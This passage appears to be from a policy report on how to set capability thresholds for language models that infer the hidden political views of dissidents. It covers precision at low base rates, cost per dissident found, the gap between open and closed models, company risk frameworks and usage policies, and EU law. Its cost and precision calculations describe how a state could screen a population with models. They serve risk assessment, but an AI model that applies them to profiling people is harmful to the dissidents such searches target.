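Testing in this order could miss a model that detects concealment, for example from what people avoid saying. The writing exercise with volunteers in a democracy would be a fairly safe way to check for that before anyone asks exiles for their posts. The results from exiles should go first to the developer and a government safety institute that has no role in policing or intelligence. Before collecting any data, the researchers and the developer should agree on what they would do in response to each possible result. If none of the results would change the developer's plans, the test isn't worth the risk to the volunteers.

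## Which thresholds would matter

A capability threshold is a test result that a developer or regulator agrees in advance to act on. The most useful threshold for the ability to find hidden dissidents would probably combine precision at a realistic base rate with recall among people who censor themselves. No published test seems to give either figure for a current model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't track this capability in their frameworks for severe risks, and rely on usage rules instead. EU law limits companies that infer political opinions from text, but restricts intelligence services much less.

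### Why one accuracy figure isn't enough

Three invented models each classify 80% of people correctly in a balanced test.

| | Recall | False positive rate | Precision if 1% are dissidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 99% | 39% | 2.5% |
| Model B | 80% | 20% | 3.9% |
| Model C | 61% | 1% | 38% |

Under a threshold of 80% accuracy, these models would count as equally dangerous, although a flag from model C is about 15 times as likely to be right as one from model A. Accuracy also leaves out what the government could do without the model, what the search would cost, whether the people in the test were hiding anything, and whether a freely available model performs as well. Five other measures would fill these gaps.

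### Gain over a demographic guess

A government usually already knows people's age, sex, ethnicity and address. A model adds information only if it can tell apart people who match on all of these but disagree about politics. Testers could measure the gain as the AUC within pairs of people matched this way, or as the difference in macro F1 between the model and a simple regression on demographics.

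The gain over guessing from demographics alone matters most to people whose views are unusual for their group, such as an opponent of the government in a village that supports it, because a demographic guess would misjudge them.

Nobody knows how much better current models do than a guess based on demographics alone. Lee and colleagues compared their models with random guessing but not with a demographic guess. If that guess had scored 0.65 on their users, GPT-4o's scores of 0.670 to 0.722 on filtered text would be a gain of only 0.02 to 0.07.

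A small gain over demographic guessing wouldn't make a model safe, because a state can persecute an ethnic minority using demographic guesses alone. This measure is therefore more useful for deciding whether to run harder tests than whether to restrict a model.

### Precision at a realistic base rate

Precision affects what a government can do with a flag. If 4% of flags are right, police might read more of each flagged person's messages. If half are right, a police force that doesn't mind mistakes could start making arrests.

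Half of the flags in a real search will be right if the share that are right in a balanced test equals one minus the base rate. That share is 90% if a tenth of the population are dissidents, 99% if 1% are, and 99.9% if 0.1% are. For example, if 99% of flags are right in a balanced test, a flag multiplies the odds that someone is a dissident by 99, which turns prior odds of 1 to 99 into even odds.

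GPT-4o seems to be far from this threshold. Suppose 85% of its most confident guesses were right, which is roughly in line with its scores. If 1% of people held a belief, only about 5% of those it flagged as holding that belief would hold it. Newer models may do better, but nobody has published a test of this.

One reasonable trigger would be 50% precision at a 1% base rate with at least 10% recall. At 10% recall, a model would need a false positive rate of about 0.1%, which testers could check with several thousand volunteers. The 50% figure is a judgement about when mass arrests become practical. Closer monitoring becomes practical at much lower precision, so a developer might start looking for this kind of misuse once a model reaches 10% precision.

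### Cost per dissident found

Anthropic warns that cheaper analysis could let small groups do work that once required an intelligence agency, and let agencies search data they hold but have never had the staff to use.

The basic formula is:

screening cost per dissident flagged = cost per person screened ÷ (base rate × recall)

At $0.10 a person, a 1% base rate and 80% recall, screening costs $0.10 ÷ 0.008, or $12.50, for each dissident flagged. Sorting the dissidents from the false positives adds the cost of checking one flag divided by the precision.

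Companies charge for models by the token, a piece of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word. The table assumes that a model reads 10,000 tokens per person, and it uses two round prices because actual prices vary widely between models. Lermen and colleagues ran the web-searching agent for $1 to $4 a person, although they used it to identify people rather than infer their beliefs. The human reader takes 13 minutes per profile, as in the study by Staab and colleagues, and earns $20 an hour. Every row assumes 80% recall, a 20% false positive rate and an hour of police time, also at $20, to check each flag.

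| Method | Cost per person screened | Screening cost per dissident flagged | Total with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model at $1 per million tokens | $0.01 | $1.25 | $516 |
| Model at $10 per million tokens | $0.10 | $12.50 | $528 |
| Web-searching agent | $1 to $4 | $125 to $500 | $640 to $1,015 |
| Human reader | $4.33 | $542 | $1,057 |

Replacing the human reader with a model at $10 per million tokens cuts the cost of screening by 98% but only halves the total cost. Police still have to check about 26 people for each dissident they find, which costs $515. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe the same problem, with alerts piling up because people have to verify them.

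Better precision would now save the police far more than cheaper models would. With 50% recall and a 1% false positive rate, screening at $0.10 a person would cost $20 per dissident, and checking would cost only about $60.

A government that punishes people without checking pays only the $12.50, and punishes about 25 innocent people for each dissident. Such a government can already afford to screen a whole population, so a threshold based on screening cost alone would come too late. The total cost is more informative, but testers can't estimate it for current models without knowing the models' precision.

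### Recall among people who censor themselves

Recall at a low false-positive rate is the share of hidden dissidents that a model flags while wrongly flagging only a very small share of other people, say 0.1%. Without that limit, a model could reach 100% recall by flagging everyone.

This threshold comes closest to the harm specific to this capability. People who oppose the government but have never criticised it in public are hard to identify without an informer or an intercepted message. A model that could identify them from ordinary text, such as recipes they have written, would remove that protection.

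Even low recall could be dangerous for people who organise. If a model has a 10% chance of flagging each dissident, independently of the others, it has about a 65% chance of flagging at least one member of a group of ten. Police who find one member may be able to reach the rest through that person's contacts.

Almost no existing evidence shows where current models stand. The most relevant is GPT-4o's results on filtered Reddit text, because avoiding political topics is a mild form of self-censorship, but those users had signalled their politics elsewhere. Lee and colleagues warn that even "privacy-aware users" who share only non-political posts may be vulnerable. This is plausible but untested.

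### The gap between closed and open-weight models

The last measure compares the best closed model with the best open-weight model on the same test. The gap indicates how much harm a developer could prevent by restricting its own model, since a government can run an open-weight model on its own computers, as Mali's intelligence service does.

The gap between open-weight models and Claude looks small on some related tasks. In Anthropic's test of locating people from their posts, GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, had a median error of 31.0 km, against 31.3 km for Claude Sonnet 5 and 20.1 km for the best Claude model. Anthropic thinks the core abilities are now common across models, but adds that the test's limits on web searching may have hidden a larger gap.

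Closed models might have a larger lead over open ones in a search for people who hide their politics, because Kimi K3 fell behind at linking accounts when the invented protesters were more careful. The Debate.org and Reddit tests can't settle this, since both models they used are now old.

### How much does accuracy matter?

Some of the harm does not depend on accurate inference. If people believe that AI can detect disloyalty, they censor themselves whether or not it can. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching. Arbitrary flags can also give officials a pretext, as happened with the Henan bank depositors. A capability threshold is of little use to anyone who worries mainly about these harms.

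Anastasopoulos and Lian argue, though, that the bluff can collapse once people see the system fail, and they want democracies to publicise such failures. In Iran, they report, street cameras that looked for unveiled women didn't stop women defying the dress code. The government survived the mass protests of January 2026 through extreme violence, not technology. A credible test showing that models are bad at finding hidden dissidents could therefore help by making people less afraid.

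A second argument is that only reliable detection of silent opponents would change what a state can do. Secret police could frighten people and invent pretexts long before computers existed, but they couldn't find an opponent who had told nobody. Anastasopoulos and Lian partly support this argument. They see a difference in kind between confirming the identity of a known suspect and searching through millions of people whom the state has no prior reason to suspect, and they doubt that AI can do the second reliably.

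A third argument is that open-weight models have made capability thresholds irrelevant, so only rules on use and data can help. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses related reasoning about catastrophic risks. Because the overall risk depends on every developer, the company no longer commits to meeting its industry-wide recommendations alone. Lee and colleagues call for updated privacy regulations. But a repressive government writes its own rules, so other countries' rules mainly bind the companies that sell it tools or hold its citizens' data.

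The first argument is a good reason to ban political profiling by police at any level of accuracy. Accuracy still matters, though, because a reliable search would find silent opponents whom a bluff would mostly miss. The second argument gives the best basis for a capability threshold, and the third affects what should happen when a model crosses it. If only a closed model has crossed the threshold, its developer can restrict access. If an open-weight model has crossed it, the developer can no longer do that, but activists still need a warning and platforms can still limit bulk access to people's posts.

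### What AI companies track and what they ban

A framework for severe risks normally commits a company to test its models for certain capabilities and to strengthen its safeguards if a model has them, while a usage rule only tells customers what they may not do. The table covers five frameworks: Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. None of them lists surveillance or persecution as a capability to track.

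| Framework | Main risks covered |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, machine-learning research and misalignment |
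| Shanghai AI Lab, July 2025 | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation, uncontrolled AI research, deception, self-replication, collusion |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation |

Anthropic's policy covers catastrophic risks, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and leaves other concerns to its usage rules and its research on societal impacts. The persecution of thousands of people in one country might not count as catastrophic in this sense. But the policy sets only a minimum for what Anthropic's risk reports must cover, so the company could add surveillance to the reports without changing the policy.

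Companies that sign the EU code must also look for systemic risks beyond the four it names, including risks to fundamental rights such as privacy. A company could treat mass political profiling as one of these risks, but the code doesn't require a specific test for it. OpenAI (2026) has published a separate framework explaining how its practices fit the code.

The usage rules address surveillance much more directly. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits tracking people through their online activities, communications or associations without their consent, including by analysing data collected earlier. It also prohibits compiling dossiers to surveil or harm someone. It explicitly mentions inferring political opinions only in relation to biometric data, but the broader bans on tracking and dossiers would cover a police search of people's posts. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage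 Policy* also prohibits using agents to build profiles based on sensitive characteristics.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) go further on inference. They forbid classifying individuals by their social behaviour or personal traits, and give "inferring sensitive attributes" as an example. Police and intelligence uses need OpenAI's approval. Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI, updated in December 2024, bars tracking or monitoring people without their consent.

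Anthropic and OpenAI can make exceptions for governments. Anthropic may tailor its restrictions in a government contract if it considers the safeguards adequate. OpenAI's principles for national security partnerships rule out supporting mass domestic surveillance, including inferring sensitive traits about identifiable people and using those traits to disadvantage them. "Domestic" covers a government's own population and others within its jurisdiction, so this rule doesn't clearly protect exiles, though a separate rule against helping with gross human rights violations might.

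Keeping such a ban can hurt a company. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) reports that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

Usage rules work only if a company notices violations. Anthropic has added classifiers, automated filters that try to block this kind of misuse, but they can't detect it on a government's own computers. By tracking a threshold, a developer would at least know how much depends on those filters before it releases a model. Anthropic, for example, could add a threshold for finding hidden opponents, set at the proposed 50% precision, and respond with stronger filters and identity checks on customers when a model reaches it.

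### What EU law covers

Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, prohibits processing personal data that reveal political opinions, with some exceptions. The law doesn't define how directly the data must reveal them.

The EU's Court of Justice interpreted "sensitive data" broadly in a 2022 case, C-184/20. A Lithuanian anti-corruption law required certain people to declare their interests, and the authorities published the declarations online, including the names of spouses and partners. The Court held that publishing a partner's name could indirectly disclose someone's sexual orientation, so the stricter rules for sensitive data applied. In a 2023 case about Meta, C-252/21, it added that the prohibition on processing such data applies whether or not the information revealed is correct.

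By the same reasoning, a company that infers people's politics from their posts about cars is processing data on political opinions, even if no post mentions politics and some guesses are wrong. But neither judgment concerned a language model, and inferring someone's sexual orientation from a partner's name takes only one step. It is less clear how the rule applies to weak clues. If a latte order counts as political data because it raises the odds that the person is liberal, almost everything anyone writes would count. One workable approach would be to apply the stricter rules once someone uses the data to infer a person's politics.

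The scope of the exceptions is also unclear. A company may process sensitive data with a person's explicit consent, or if the person has "manifestly made public" the data. The second exception covers someone who posts support for a party, but arguably not someone whose politics a model infers from their posts about cooking.

The EU's AI Act is narrower on this point. Article 5 bans AI systems that sort individuals by their biometric data to infer their political opinions or certain other traits, such as religious beliefs. Biometric data come from measuring people's bodies or behaviour, such as their faces, voices or typing rhythm. The ban therefore covers guessing a person's politics from a photograph of their face, but not from the meaning of what they write. Other parts of Article 5, such as the bans on certain kinds of social scoring and on predicting crimes solely from a person's profile,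 could apply to some text-based systems.

The GDPR and the AI Act apply least to the searches that would do the most harm. Police work against crime falls under a separate directive, which lets police process data on political opinions only where strictly necessary and with safeguards. National security is outside the scope of both laws, and neither can do much about a foreign security service.

European human rights law does bind police and intelligence services, and has already limited one kind of political surveillance. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe a Russian activist whom Moscow's subway cameras identified after he protested alone in 2019. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that using facial recognition in this way, without strict legal safeguards, violated his right to privacy. Russia had stopped recognising the court's authority the year before.
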